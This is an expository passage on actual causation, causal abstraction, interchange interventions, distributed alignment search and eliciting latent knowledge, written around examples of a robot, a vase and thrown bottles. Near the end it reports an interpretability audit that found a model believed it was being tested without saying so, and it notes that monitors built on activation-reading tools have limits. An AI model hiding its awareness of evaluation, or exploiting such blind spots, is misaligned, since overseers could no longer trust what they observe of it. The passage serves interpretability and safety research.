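In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern calls a larger model a conservative extension of a smaller one if the two agree on every statement that mentions only their shared variables, including statements about what would happen under interventions on those variables. The chain C → D → E is a conservative extension of the chain without D, and the five-variable model of the bottle is a conservative extension of the three-variable model.

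The causes can still differ, because the larger model has new witnesses. Halpern finds that under the 2005 definition, an event can alternate infinitely often between being a cause and not being one as a modeller keeps adding variables conservatively. He prevents this by ranking states by how normal they are and accepting a test only if the state it produces is at least as normal as the actual one. Under suitable assumptions about the ranking, new variables can then turn a cause into a non-cause but can never turn it back. Billy's throw changes in this direction under the 2005 definition, from a cause in the three-variable model to a non-cause in the five-variable one.

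Under the modified definition, single events change in the opposite direction, only from non-cause to cause, as Suzy's throw does, and no ranking is needed. If X = x is a cause in the smaller model, the test that shows this uses only shared variables, so it has the same result in the larger model. A single event is also always minimal, so X = x remains a cause however many variables we add conservatively. Parts of causes, however, can stop being parts of causes, as Billy's throw does.

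### The fish doorbell

In Utrecht, an underwater camera films fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public can ring an online doorbell when they see fish, and the lock's operator can also watch the video. *Actual causality in fault trees* models how the lock might fail to open. EF is 1 if the electricity fails, PF is 1 if the public fails to act, and OF is 1 if the operator does. LF is 1 if the lock fails to open, which happens if the electricity fails or if both the public and the operator fail:

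LF = max(EF, min(PF, OF))

A second model adds a variable for a failed alert, AF = min(PF, OF), so that LF = max(EF, AF). The two models are logically equivalent, and the second is a conservative extension of the first. Suppose the power is out and nobody from the public is watching, but the operator is attentive, so EF = 1, PF = 1 and OF = 0. The table shows whether the public's failure was a cause of the lock's failure.

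| Definition | Model without AF | Model with AF |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Yes | No |
| Updated (2005) | No | No |
| Modified (2015) | No | No |

In the model without AF, the original definition lets us imagine that the power is on and the operator is inattentive. The public's failure then determines whether the lock opens, so it is a cause. In the model with AF, the lock must also still fail to open when we return AF to its actual value of 0. It opens instead, so the public's failure is not a cause. The updated definition also requires the effect to occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we turn the power on but leave the operator attentive, the lock opens, so the public's failure is not a cause in either model.

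These models are fault trees, which engineers use to represent how component failures combine through "and" and "or". The paper proves that in any fault tree, the modified definition's verdicts on component failures depend only on which combinations of them make the system fail, not on the intermediate steps. This is because undoing one failure can never create another. If an intermediate step failed, holding it at "failed" can only help the system to fail, and if it didn't fail, holding it changes nothing. A witness therefore never helps to remove the effect. But in two equivalent trees from the paper, the updated definition gives different verdicts on a component that can never affect whether the system fails.

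In the bottle and parcel models, one event can prevent another, so these models are not fault trees. Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, and choosing the north road keeps the parcel off the south road. In cases like these, the modified definition's verdicts can depend on which variables a model includes.

The paper calls the original definition's sensitivity "a feature, not a bug", because an intermediate step is a real event that might fail for a reason the modeller missed.

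### Removing inessential variables

*How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow, 2022) gives a case with the same equations as the parcel example. An MI6 agent gives poison to a foreign president's chef (M = 1). The chef poisons the food (P = 1) and the president dies (D = 1). A CIA agent had planned to set off a bomb (B = 1) but abandoned the plan after seeing the MI6 agent act. The equations are P = M, B = 1 − M and D = max(P, B). M corresponds to choosing the north road, P to the parcel being on that road, B to the parcel being on the other road, and D to the delivery.

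Most people would say the MI6 agent caused the death, but many would deny that the choice of road caused the delivery. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can give both verdicts. The modified definition counts both as causes, with B or S as the witness. If we drop the witness variable by substituting its equation, the equation for the death becomes D = max(P, 1 − M), and neither the agent's action nor the choice of road is a cause.

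Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, proposes a theory whose verdicts survive such removals. The theory appeared in print in 2021 as *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*. It specifies two kinds of inessential variable:

- A variable with no causes in the model is inessential if we can replace it with its actual value and every remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. For example, a model of a match doesn't need a variable for oxygen if oxygen was present. If it was absent, substituting that fact would leave an equation on which the match never lights.
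- An intermediate variable is inessential if it has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and the cause doesn't also affect that effect directly. The remaining equations must again be able to produce every value.

B is inessential by the second rule, but BH in the five-variable model of the bottle is not, because it depends on both Billy's throw and Suzy's hit. Replacing Billy's throw with its actual value first doesn't change this, because Suzy's hit still affects the bottle both directly and through BH.

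The theory divides values into defaults, such as a person doing nothing, and deviant values, such as a person planting a bomb. It counts C = c as a cause of E = e if a causal path runs from C to E. On such a path, each value must depend on the one before it, and the contrasts must match from step to step. The variables at both ends must have deviant values and default contrasts. So must the variables where a side route leaves and rejoins the path, if changing the variable where it leaves would alter what the side route contributes.

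The theory can test dependence within a single equation, so B is unnecessary. In D = max(P, 1 − M), we change P to 0 but leave M at 1, and D becomes 0. The death therefore depends on the poisoned food even in the smaller model. This method applies only between deviant values with default contrasts. For other steps, the theory uses ordinary but-for dependence in the whole model. Neither road is the default, so there is no causal path from the choice of road to the delivery, with or without S.

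Gallow considers requiring every value on the path to be deviant, which would fit the idea that a cause produces its effect through an unbroken process. But this would make the verdict depend again on which variables the model includes. Suppose a burglar's accomplice disables an alarm and the burglar then steals some jewels. The alarm's silence is a default value in the middle of the path, so the stricter condition would count disabling the alarm as a cause only if the model left out the alarm's silence. Gallow's weaker condition counts it as a cause in both models.

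### Causal claims that survive added variables

Gallow later gave up full invariance because of two stories with the same equations. In one, Fozzie and Harry each have a switch, and money burns if the switches don't match, which they don't at the start. Fozzie flips his switch to make them match, and Harry, who wants the money to burn, flips his. In the other, Kermit activates a bomb, and Miss Piggy would have activated a second one if Kermit had not. The money burns if exactly one bomb is active.

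Kermit seems to have caused the money to burn, but Fozzie doesn't. Yet if we drop the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb, which is inessential by the second rule, Kermit's model has the same equations and defaults as Fozzie's, so an invariant theory has to give the same verdict on both. Gallow considers whether Kermit's bad intentions explain the difference in intuitions, but the intuitions stay the same if Kermit was trying to save the money or if Fozzie was trying to burn it.

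The new theory, published in 2023, traces consequences forward from a candidate cause, one equation at a time. At each new variable, we change all of its direct causes already in the process and check whether its value changes. We must include every deviant consequence. We may leave out default consequences, but if we include one, we must trace everything that follows from it until the branches rejoin. The candidate is a cause if the effect is a consequence at the end of such a process and no smaller process would suffice.

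Starting from the MI6 agent's action, we must include the poisoned food but may leave out the absence of an explosion, which is a default. The death then follows from the poisoned food. For the parcel, the choice of road is itself a default consequence, so we must trace both roads. Changing both leaves the parcel on the other road, and it still arrives. The same steps applied to the smaller models give the remaining verdicts in this table, where "smaller" means without B or S.

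| Definition | MI6 agent, full model | MI6 agent, smaller model | Choice of road, full model | Choice of road, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Gallow 2021 | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Gallow 2023 | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Gallow shows that adding an inessential intermediate variable never overturns a causal claim under the 2023 theory, because the process can run through the new variable. But the modified definition already has this property for single events. The main advantage of the 2023 theory is that it separates the agent from the choice of road. Its negative verdicts are only provisional, as the agent's case shows, so a small model could not establish that a robot did not cause a breakage.

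### The price of defaults

Both of Gallow's theories require someone to decide which values are defaults. Gallow suggests that a value is probably a default if it is natural to describe it as "nothing happened", or if we would expect it to persist when left alone. It also helps to ask what we imagine when we suppose that an event didn't occur. Without the poisoning, for example, we imagine the chef cooking an ordinary meal, not shooting someone. In the 2023 theory, values can be defaults to different degrees. For the chef, standing idle is more of a default than cooking an ordinary meal, which is more of a default than cooking a poisoned one.

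Gallow concedes that such a theory is incomplete without an independent account of defaults. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, argues that people who regard causation as an objective part of the world have reason to resist adding such a normative element. The robot also faces a practical difficulty, because "the vase is intact" is a plausible default, but a pixel brightness of 0.4 is not obviously more or less of a default than 0.5.

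McDonald proposes a rule about variables that is meant to make the ranking unnecessary. A suitable model must include a variable between X and Z if adding it would leave X with a direct effect on Z as well as one through the new variable. The rule excludes the three-variable model of the bottle, since Suzy's throw would still affect the bottle directly if we added only BH. But it doesn't settle the parcel case under the modified definition. With N in the model, adding S removes the direct effect of the choice on the delivery, so the rule allows S without requiring it.

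### When two models are equivalent

Another approach is to decide first which models are equivalent and then require a definition of cause to agree across them. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) does this for models that share some variables, with any outside factors that appear only in the larger model held at one fixed setting. Equivalent models should agree on all the essential causal information about the shared variables, which does not include the number of steps or paths between two variables.

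Part of this information is which variables can affect which. Suppose E = 2C in one model, while another has A = C, B = C and E = A + B. Changing C from 1 to 0 changes E from 2 to 0 in both, but in the second model no single path accounts for the whole change. Beckers therefore defines joint ancestry through steps between sets of variables, here from C to A and B together, and then to E. At each step, changing the first set must be enough to change the next, with certain other variables held fixed. These fixed variables can have any values for potential joint ancestors, but must have their actual values in the context for actual joint ancestors.

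The other part concerns what guarantees what. Beckers distinguishes three relations between a setting x and a result y:

- x is directly sufficient for y if setting x produces y whatever the context and the values of all other variables.
- x is sufficient for y if a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from x to y.
- x is weakly sufficient for y in a context if setting x there results in y while the other variables follow their equations.

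Two models are structurally equivalent if they have the same potential and actual joint ancestors among the shared variables, and functionally equivalent if they have the same sufficiency relations. Causal equivalence requires both. Requiring agreement on direct sufficiency would be too strict, because a larger model could then add variables only at the ends of chains. Agreement on weak sufficiency is essentially Halpern's conservative extension.

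Theorem 1 states that functionally equivalent models are also conservatively equivalent. Suppose we set the outside factors and every shared variable except one. In the smaller model, this setting is directly sufficient for the remaining variable's value. By functional equivalence, it is also sufficient for that value in the larger model. Halpern had already proved that agreement on these settings implies agreement on all others. Theorem 2 states that if X is an ancestor of Y in the smaller of two conservatively equivalent models, it is also an ancestor of Y in the larger one. The converse is false, since the larger model may contain a connection that the smaller one lacks.

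Beckers's Example 6 shows why conservative extension is too weak. The larger model has these equations:

- C = D, A = 1 − D and F = 1 − C
- B = 1 if A = 1 and C = 0, and otherwise 0
- E = max(B, C, F)

Dropping B leaves E = max(A, C, F). The two models agree on every statement about the variables they share and are structurally equivalent. But A = 1 is sufficient for E = 1 only in the smaller model, because in the larger one A can affect E only through B, and C = 1 blocks that path.

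By the same test, the two models of the bottle are not equivalent in Beckers's sense. Billy's throw is sufficient for the bottle to shatter in the three-variable model but not in the five-variable one, where Suzy's hit can block it. A stable definition may therefore give different verdicts in the two models. The MI6 agent is a harder case for the modified definition. Beckers notes that Gallow's conditions for removing a variable are enough for causal equivalence, so dropping B should not have changed the verdict.

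Actual joint ancestry is the same in all equivalent models, so it is a natural starting point for a stable definition of cause. But Beckers objects that it is transitive, whereas philosophers now broadly agree that actual causation is not. If smoking gives someone cancer, the cancer leads to chemotherapy, and the chemotherapy saves the patient's life, the smoking still didn't cause the patient to survive. Actual joint ancestry also links the choice of the north road to the delivery, through N.

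Beckers's other objection uses the equation E = (C and B) or (not C and A). We can think of C as a switch that connects a lamp to supply B when C is 1 and to supply A when C is 0. When A, B and C are all 1, the lamp runs on supply B. Yet A = 1 and C = 1 are actual joint ancestors of the light, because the light goes out if we turn off supply A and switch the lamp to it. It seems wrong to count the unused supply as part of the cause. A = 1 and C = 1 are also jointly a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, since changing both puts out the light and changing either alone does not.

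### Relativity to background possibilities

McDonald questions whether disagreement between models is a problem at all. If an event counts as a cause whenever it is a cause in at least one suitable model, adding a variable to one model doesn't overturn the final verdict. Disagreement is a more serious problem for theories that rely on a single model. Gallow points out that the "at least one" policy has a drawback, since showing that something was not a cause requires checking every correct model.

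McDonald also argues that a model is accurate only relative to background possibilities, which specify what could have varied. In the railway example, a model can have a separate variable for each track only if there could have been a second train, because a single train can't occupy both. Otherwise it needs one variable for the track. Whether flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival depends on which of these models is used. On this view, full invariance is the wrong aim, because the two models assume different possibilities and a definition that gave the same verdict in both would not reflect that difference.

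Someone writing a requirement would then have to decide which background possibilities to include, rather than which definition of causation to use. To require "Do not cause the delivery", they would also have to specify whether a parcel sent south could have failed to reach the south road. That question is easier to answer than what causation is, although a robot's model may include many possibilities that its user never considered.

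### From dropped variables to merged ones

These stability results all concern models whose shared variables keep their meaning. Beckers planned to extend equivalence to an arbitrary state map τ by requiring certain causal relations to hold between two settings in one model exactly when they hold between those settings' images under τ in the other. This is not straightforward, because τ applies to complete states, whereas a cause usually involves only a few variables.

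Such an extension might exclude pairs of models like those in the parcel example. The choice of road and the delivery have the same meaning in the low-level model and in the model that counts occupied roads. The choice is an ancestor of the delivery in the low-level model but not in the count model, where the count is always 1. If the extension compared ancestry, the two models would not be equivalent, even though one is a constructive abstraction of the other. A definition could then be stable in Beckers's sense and still give different verdicts about the parcel in the two models.

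Gallow's theories give the same verdict about the parcel in both models, that the choice is not a cause. But their verdicts about the bottle change when we merge SH and BH into a count of rocks that hit it. Under both theories, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself in the five-variable model, but in the count model the throws are only jointly a cause, as under the modified definition. The 2021 theory could rule out the count model because no combination of throws makes the count 2. Replacing the count with a variable for whether any rock hit would fix this without changing the verdict.

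Merging values can also remove the default that a theory relies on. If we merge the chef's ordinary and poisoned meals into "cooked a meal", the only alternative left is standing idle, so we can no longer compare the poisoned meal with an ordinary one. A state map doesn't rank defaults, so someone would have to supply one ranking for the person's concepts and another for the robot's variables, and the two might not match.

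## Approximate maps and maps learned from neural networks

The maps in the examples so far were exact, and we could write each one down in full. A robot that predicts with a neural network comes with no such map, so people have to search for one among the network's thousands or millions of numbers. The best map they find will probably be wrong some of the time.

### Measuring the error

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use El Niño as an example. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model, which other researchers had learned from data, has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The high-level model's predictions are informative but don't exactly match those of the low-level model.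 Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue that high-level models in science are generally approximate in this way, and they propose measuring the mismatch.

As in an exact abstraction, there are two routes from a low-level context u and an allowed intervention i to a high-level state. We now choose a distance d between high-level states and look for the worst case:

error = max over u and i of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

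We may use whichever surjective context map τ_U makes this error smallest. If the error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with bound α. If the error is 0, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

The paper lets the modeller choose the distance because people care about different things. One option is to square the difference in each variable, multiply it by a weight, add up the results and take the square root. A researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of 0, but the bound then doesn't limit the error in that variable. With a weight of w, a bound of α allows an error of up to α/√w. For example, if damage to the vase has a weight of 0.25, a bound of 0.05 allows damage to be wrong by up to 0.10.

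### When a verdict survives

Suppose the high-level model measures damage from 0 to 1, and the effect is damage of at least 0.5. In this model, the damage was 0.80 and would have been 0.40 if the robot had not bumped the shelf, so the bump is a but-for cause. The error bound applies directly to damage, so the low-level figures can differ from these two values by at most that bound.

| Error bound | Actual damage in the low-level model | Damage without the bump | Is the bump still a but-for cause? |
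|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.55 | Perhaps not |

For the verdict to carry over, the error bound must be smaller than 0.10, because the damage without the bump is that far below the threshold. The bound must also not exceed 0.30, the amount by which the actual damage is above the threshold. This second limit would matter if the actual damage were 0.52 in the high-level model, since a bound of 0.05 would then allow a low-level value of 0.47, at which the effect would not have happened.

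If a witness comes in degrees, error in its value can use up some of the margin. Suppose the test holds the tilt of the shelf at its actual value, which is 0.30 in the high-level model. If the bound on tilt is also 0.05, the actual low-level tilt may correspond to 0.35, and holding it fixed then corresponds to setting the high-level tilt to 0.35 instead of 0.30. If damage rises by 2 for each unit of tilt, the high-level model now gives damage of 0.50 without the bump instead of 0.40. The low-level figure could be as high as 0.55, so a bound of 0.05 is no longer enough. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no witness whose two values are a distance of 1 apart, because any bound below 1 forces the models to agree on its value.

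A verdict that something was not a cause is harder to preserve. Every high-level test would have to leave the damage at no less than 0.5 plus the error bound, and this would still not cover low-level tests that have no high-level counterpart.

The bound also has to cover changes to several variables at once, because a typical test for actual causation changes one variable while holding others fixed. An older measure, Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance, counts the pairs of variables for which changing the first has a different effect on the second in the two models. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* compares the models under arbitrary interventions, because variables sometimes act together.

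The robot's model may itself be slightly wrong about the world. Suppose its error, measured in its own variables, is at most α, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of it. The paper shows that the high-level model's error relative to the real system is then at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies a difference between the two low-level models' predictions. k can be very large. If a vase is at the edge of a shelf, a difference of 0.001 in its position may decide whether it falls. If "intact" and "broken" are a distance of 1 apart, k is 1,000. When α is 0.001, the bound is therefore 1, which allows either answer.

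### Why a small average error is not enough

For models with probabilities, the paper also defines an average error. For each allowed intervention, it averages the distance over contexts, weighted by their probability. The error is the largest of these averages.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely contexts. In 99 of them, the two models give the same outcome without the bump. In the last, the high-level model gives damage of 0.40 without the bump and the low-level model gives 0.90. The average error is only 0.005, but if the last context is the actual one, the bump is a but-for cause of the damage only in the high-level model.

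The average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average is 0.005, errors of 0.10 or more can occur in at most 5 percent of contexts, since any more would push the average above 0.005. But vases seldom break, and if one breaks in only 1 percent of contexts, the error could be large in every one of them. Those are the only contexts where anyone asks whether the robot caused the break. The paper's other measure, the probability of an error above a chosen size, has the same weakness unless someone calculates it for breakages alone.

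A third kind of average is taken over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. In principle, we could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so the paper weights each low-level version by its probability. This weighting makes sense for predicting what the heater will do. It helps identify an actual cause only if we want the alternative that would probably have happened, as when Halpern and Pass ask which code Bob would have entered if he had stayed with the bomb.

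Averaging over contexts is still stricter than comparing probability distributions. The two staircase lamp models have the same distributions under every allowed intervention, but the downstairs switch affects the lamp only in the low-level model. However we pair the contexts, the lamps therefore disagree for one of the two switch positions in each pair. If a disagreement counts as a distance of 1, the average error is at least 0.5 for one of the positions. The paper states that the average error is 0 exactly when the two models have the same distributions under every allowed intervention, but this example shows that matching distributions do not guarantee an error of 0.

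### Swapping parts of two runs

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. To find a high-level variable in a network, researchers look for activations that play the same causal role. Their standard test, the interchange intervention, copies activations from one run of the network into another.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* applies the test to a task that Geiger and colleagues had used. The input is four items, each a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The correct output is "yes" if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal, and "no" otherwise. The network has three layers with 16 activations each, and is right more than 99 percent of the time.

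The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is. To check whether the network works this way, we choose two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if its first variable had the value it takes for the source.

| Run of the algorithm | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
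|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first answer from the source | No | No | Yes |

We then do the same in the network:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly represent "the first pair is equal".
2. Run it on the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
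3. Compare the result with the algorithm's answer, which here is "yes".

This is a good test because the network outputs "no" for both unaltered inputs, so it can't pass by repeating either output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Distributed alignment search

The first version of this test swapped individual neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many of them. Suppose that two neurons hold p + q and p − q, where p and q are the variables we want. In the base, p = 1 and q = 0, so the neurons hold 1 and 1. In the source, p = 0 and q = 1, so they hold 1 and −1. Taking p from the source should give p = 0 and q = 0, so both neurons should hold 0. Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, since it holds 1 in both runs. Swapping the second neuron, or both, gives 1 and −1, which changes q as well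 as p.

The swap works if we first change coordinates to p, which is half the sum of the two neurons, and q, which is half their difference. We can then replace p and convert back to neurons.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for such coordinates automatically. The researchers decide how many coordinates stand for each high-level variable, for instance eight of the 16 for each pair in the equality task. They then choose a type of reversible map, originally a rotation. For each training example, the method applies the map to a layer's activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. Whenever the output differs from the algorithm's, training adjusts the map slightly but leaves the network unchanged. The researchers then measure interchange-intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

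The training compares only outputs and doesn't construct the part of τ that would translate the coordinates into "equal" or "unequal". Researchers take a high score as sufficient evidence that a suitable τ exists.

### Do these tests cover actual causes?

Interchange interventions can change a candidate cause while holding a witness at its actual value. If the candidate is part of the input, we run the network on the altered input and copy in the witness's value from the actual run. For example, to test whether Suzy's throw is a cause in a network that represents the five-variable model of the bottle, we run the network with only Billy throwing and copy in "Billy's rock does not hit" from the run where both throw. If the candidate is an intermediate variable, we take its new value from another run and the witness's value from the actual one. Distributed alignment search allows both replacements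 because it can swap several variables at once, each from a different source.

It also allows combinations of swapped values that do not occur in any single run, which the test of Suzy's throw requires. Each value only has to be one that the algorithm produces for some input or after other swaps of this kind.

Some tests for actual causes still can't be done. In the parcel example, the number of roads in use is 1 whichever road the depot chooses, so no run produces the value 0 needed to show that this count is a cause of the delivery. The existing tests also don't change part of a block while letting the rest respond, which is necessary for holding only the south road fixed. In the algorithms for the equality task, no intermediate variable depends on another, so a high score on that task doesn't show that a map would work when the candidate and the witness are both intermediate variables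 and one affects the other.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is also an average over tests, which matters more for ruling causes out than for establishing them. Suppose a candidate is not a cause because a yes-or-no effect persists in all 100 different tests. If the network gives the wrong result on 1 percent of tests, independently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 100 results is wrong, and a single wrong result is enough to make the candidate look like a cause.

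### Any algorithm and any network

Nothing in the definition requires the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if we allow any reversible map on each layer, we can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
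- Every layer can still lead to every output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

The match covers only interventions with values that inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally test. Roughly, the proof works because each layer retains all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. It recovers the input, computes what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and sends the swapped coordinates to activations for which the network gives that answer.

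A perfect match may therefore not determine which event was the actual cause. For example, a network might predict whether the bottle shatters based on who throws. The five-variable model, in which Suzy's rock arrives first, is one algorithm for this task, and the same model with the children's roles reversed is another. Both give the right output for every combination of throws, so if the network meets the theorem's assumptions, each algorithm has a map that matches it perfectly to the network. When both children throw, Suzy's throw is the cause according to the first map and Billy's is according to the second.

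The theorem does not establish whether anyone could find such maps in practice, so the researchers trained three kinds. One used individual neurons, one was linear (the original type of map), and one was a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary.

On the equality task, the result for each map is the best of ten training runs. Linear maps did well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, which would normally suggest that the two equalities are hard to find there. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so that conclusion seems to depend on the choice of map. The non-linear maps also reached over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

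The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task.

| Network and map | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
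|---|---|
| Pythia models with random weights, non-linear map | 100 percent at every size |
| Fully trained models that never learned the task, non-linear map | Lower than with random weights |
| Largest model throughout training, complex non-linear map | Nearly perfect, even before it could do the task |
| Largest model, linear map | Nearly perfect only once fully trained |

However, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map for an equality-task algorithm that copies the first item and computes the rest in one step. This is no better than guessing, since the output is yes or no. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to use it. So although the theorem guarantees that a map exists, training may not find it.

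### Restricting the map

An experiment in the same paper provides the best reply to the theorem. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that has found how the network represents who is giving should work for new names, so this one had apparently learned something about the particular names. The paper accepts that its theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, in which a map fits particular examples but fails on others. Testing maps on new kinds of input could therefore exclude many bad ones. But the non-linear maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so the test data must differ from the training data in relevant ways, such as by including new names.

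Another response is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as it should if the map was detecting something real. The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have been computing part of the answer themselves.

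Evidence suggests that networks represent some things non-linearly. For example, they can arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still work in some of these cases. A rotation can give the circle two coordinates of its own, and swapping both would swap the day, provided that nothing else uses them. But if the network mixes a concept with others in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and we might wrongly conclude that the robot has no such concept.

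Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models that predict a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the concept on its own, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers tried checking how much a probe could memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they never settled the argument.

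A swap may also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues found that it can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Wu and colleagues replied that this result may be an artefact of how one evaluates the swap, and that it depends on the definition of causality. The dispute resembles the one about Suzy and Billy because the effect of a swap doesn't by itself show which pathway produced the original output.

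The strictest restriction is to use the neurons as they are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) proposes that most neurons are understandable without any change of coordinates, even in very large models. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, contained almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 percent of neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this holds generally, there would be much less freedom to choose a misleading map. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and maps that used individual neurons generally had the lowest accuracy in the equality experiments. A neuron can also be easy to interpret without passing a swap test.

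### Current practice

Much recent work reads concepts out of a network without trying to match a complete algorithm. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to identify the concepts a model is representing. The method builds each map from measurements of how small changes in activations affect later ones, and mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

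*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a far more flexible approach. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. This training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The researchers confirmed the audit's findings with independent methods.

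Neither tool provides the map needed to transfer causal verdicts. From an accurate description of an activation, we can learn what the network represents at that point, but not what would happen if the fact described had been different. We could edit the description and reconstruct an activation from it, which would be something like an interchange intervention. But we would still have to check that the network then behaves as the edited description implies.

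Complete maps have also become less of a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. The team already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

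Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on which factors in the context drove a model's decision. That is a question about an actual cause, and a partial map may be enough to answer it if it covers the few variables that matter in that case. A standing requirement about vases is more demanding, because nobody knows in advance which cases will arise.

### Whether the concept is there to be found

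Even an ideal search fails if the robot's model contains nothing that corresponds to the person's concept. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look normal even if the AI's internal state reflected the theft, so people need a way to extract that information.

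"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses training a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's internal state, using cases where people already know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer these correctly, one that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms and one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two reporters disagree only when the footage misleads people, and those cases are missing from the training data because people would label them wrongly.

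A preference for simple maps may not help. If the AI has concepts very unlike ours, translating them could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say, so a penalty for complexity would favour a reporter that predicts the person's answer instead of translating. Distributed alignment search has a version of this problem. If the output is camera footage and the training examples include no tampering, a map can match "the diamond is in the vault" to "the footage shows a diamond" and still pass every test.

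Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* raises a more basic difficulty. People care about variables in their own models of the world, including many they never observe, such as whether a distant friend is happy. These variables may not correspond to anything in the world or in an AI's model. For example, someone might ask a robot to keep evil spirits out of the house. If nothing in the robot's model distinguishes a house with spirits from one without them, no state map that preserves the person's meaning can reach both high-level states. τ is then not surjective, so there is no τ-abstraction. The person could drop the requirement or explain their underlying worry, but searching the network can't determine which they should choose.

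### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed conditions under which different models must share a concept. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call a latent natural if the parts of the data are independent given its value, and we can work out its value even if we leave out any one part. The bias of a coin nearly meets these conditions when the data are several long series of tosses. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing about one series from another, and we can still estimate the bias well if we leave out any one series.

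A case with two cameras shows why this helps. Suppose the person and the robot assign the same probabilities to what the cameras will show. The person's concept is "the vase is broken", and either picture alone is enough to tell whether it is. The robot's latent is the arrangement of all the fragments, and the two pictures are independent given this arrangement. For any one arrangement, the verdicts from the two pictures are then also independent, yet they must always agree. This is possible only if neither verdict varies. So each arrangement fixes whether the vase is broken, which means the robot's latent determines the person's concept. This gives us the part of τ that we need for "broken", however strange the robot's other variables are.

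The argument needs only that the robot's latent makes the pictures independent and that the person's concept can be recovered from either picture. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which these conditions hold only approximately. The translation is then approximate too, and whether a causal verdict carries over depends on its margin.

The person and the robot also have to agree about the probabilities of what they observe. But the robot is useful partly because it predicts better than the person, so their probabilities will often differ.

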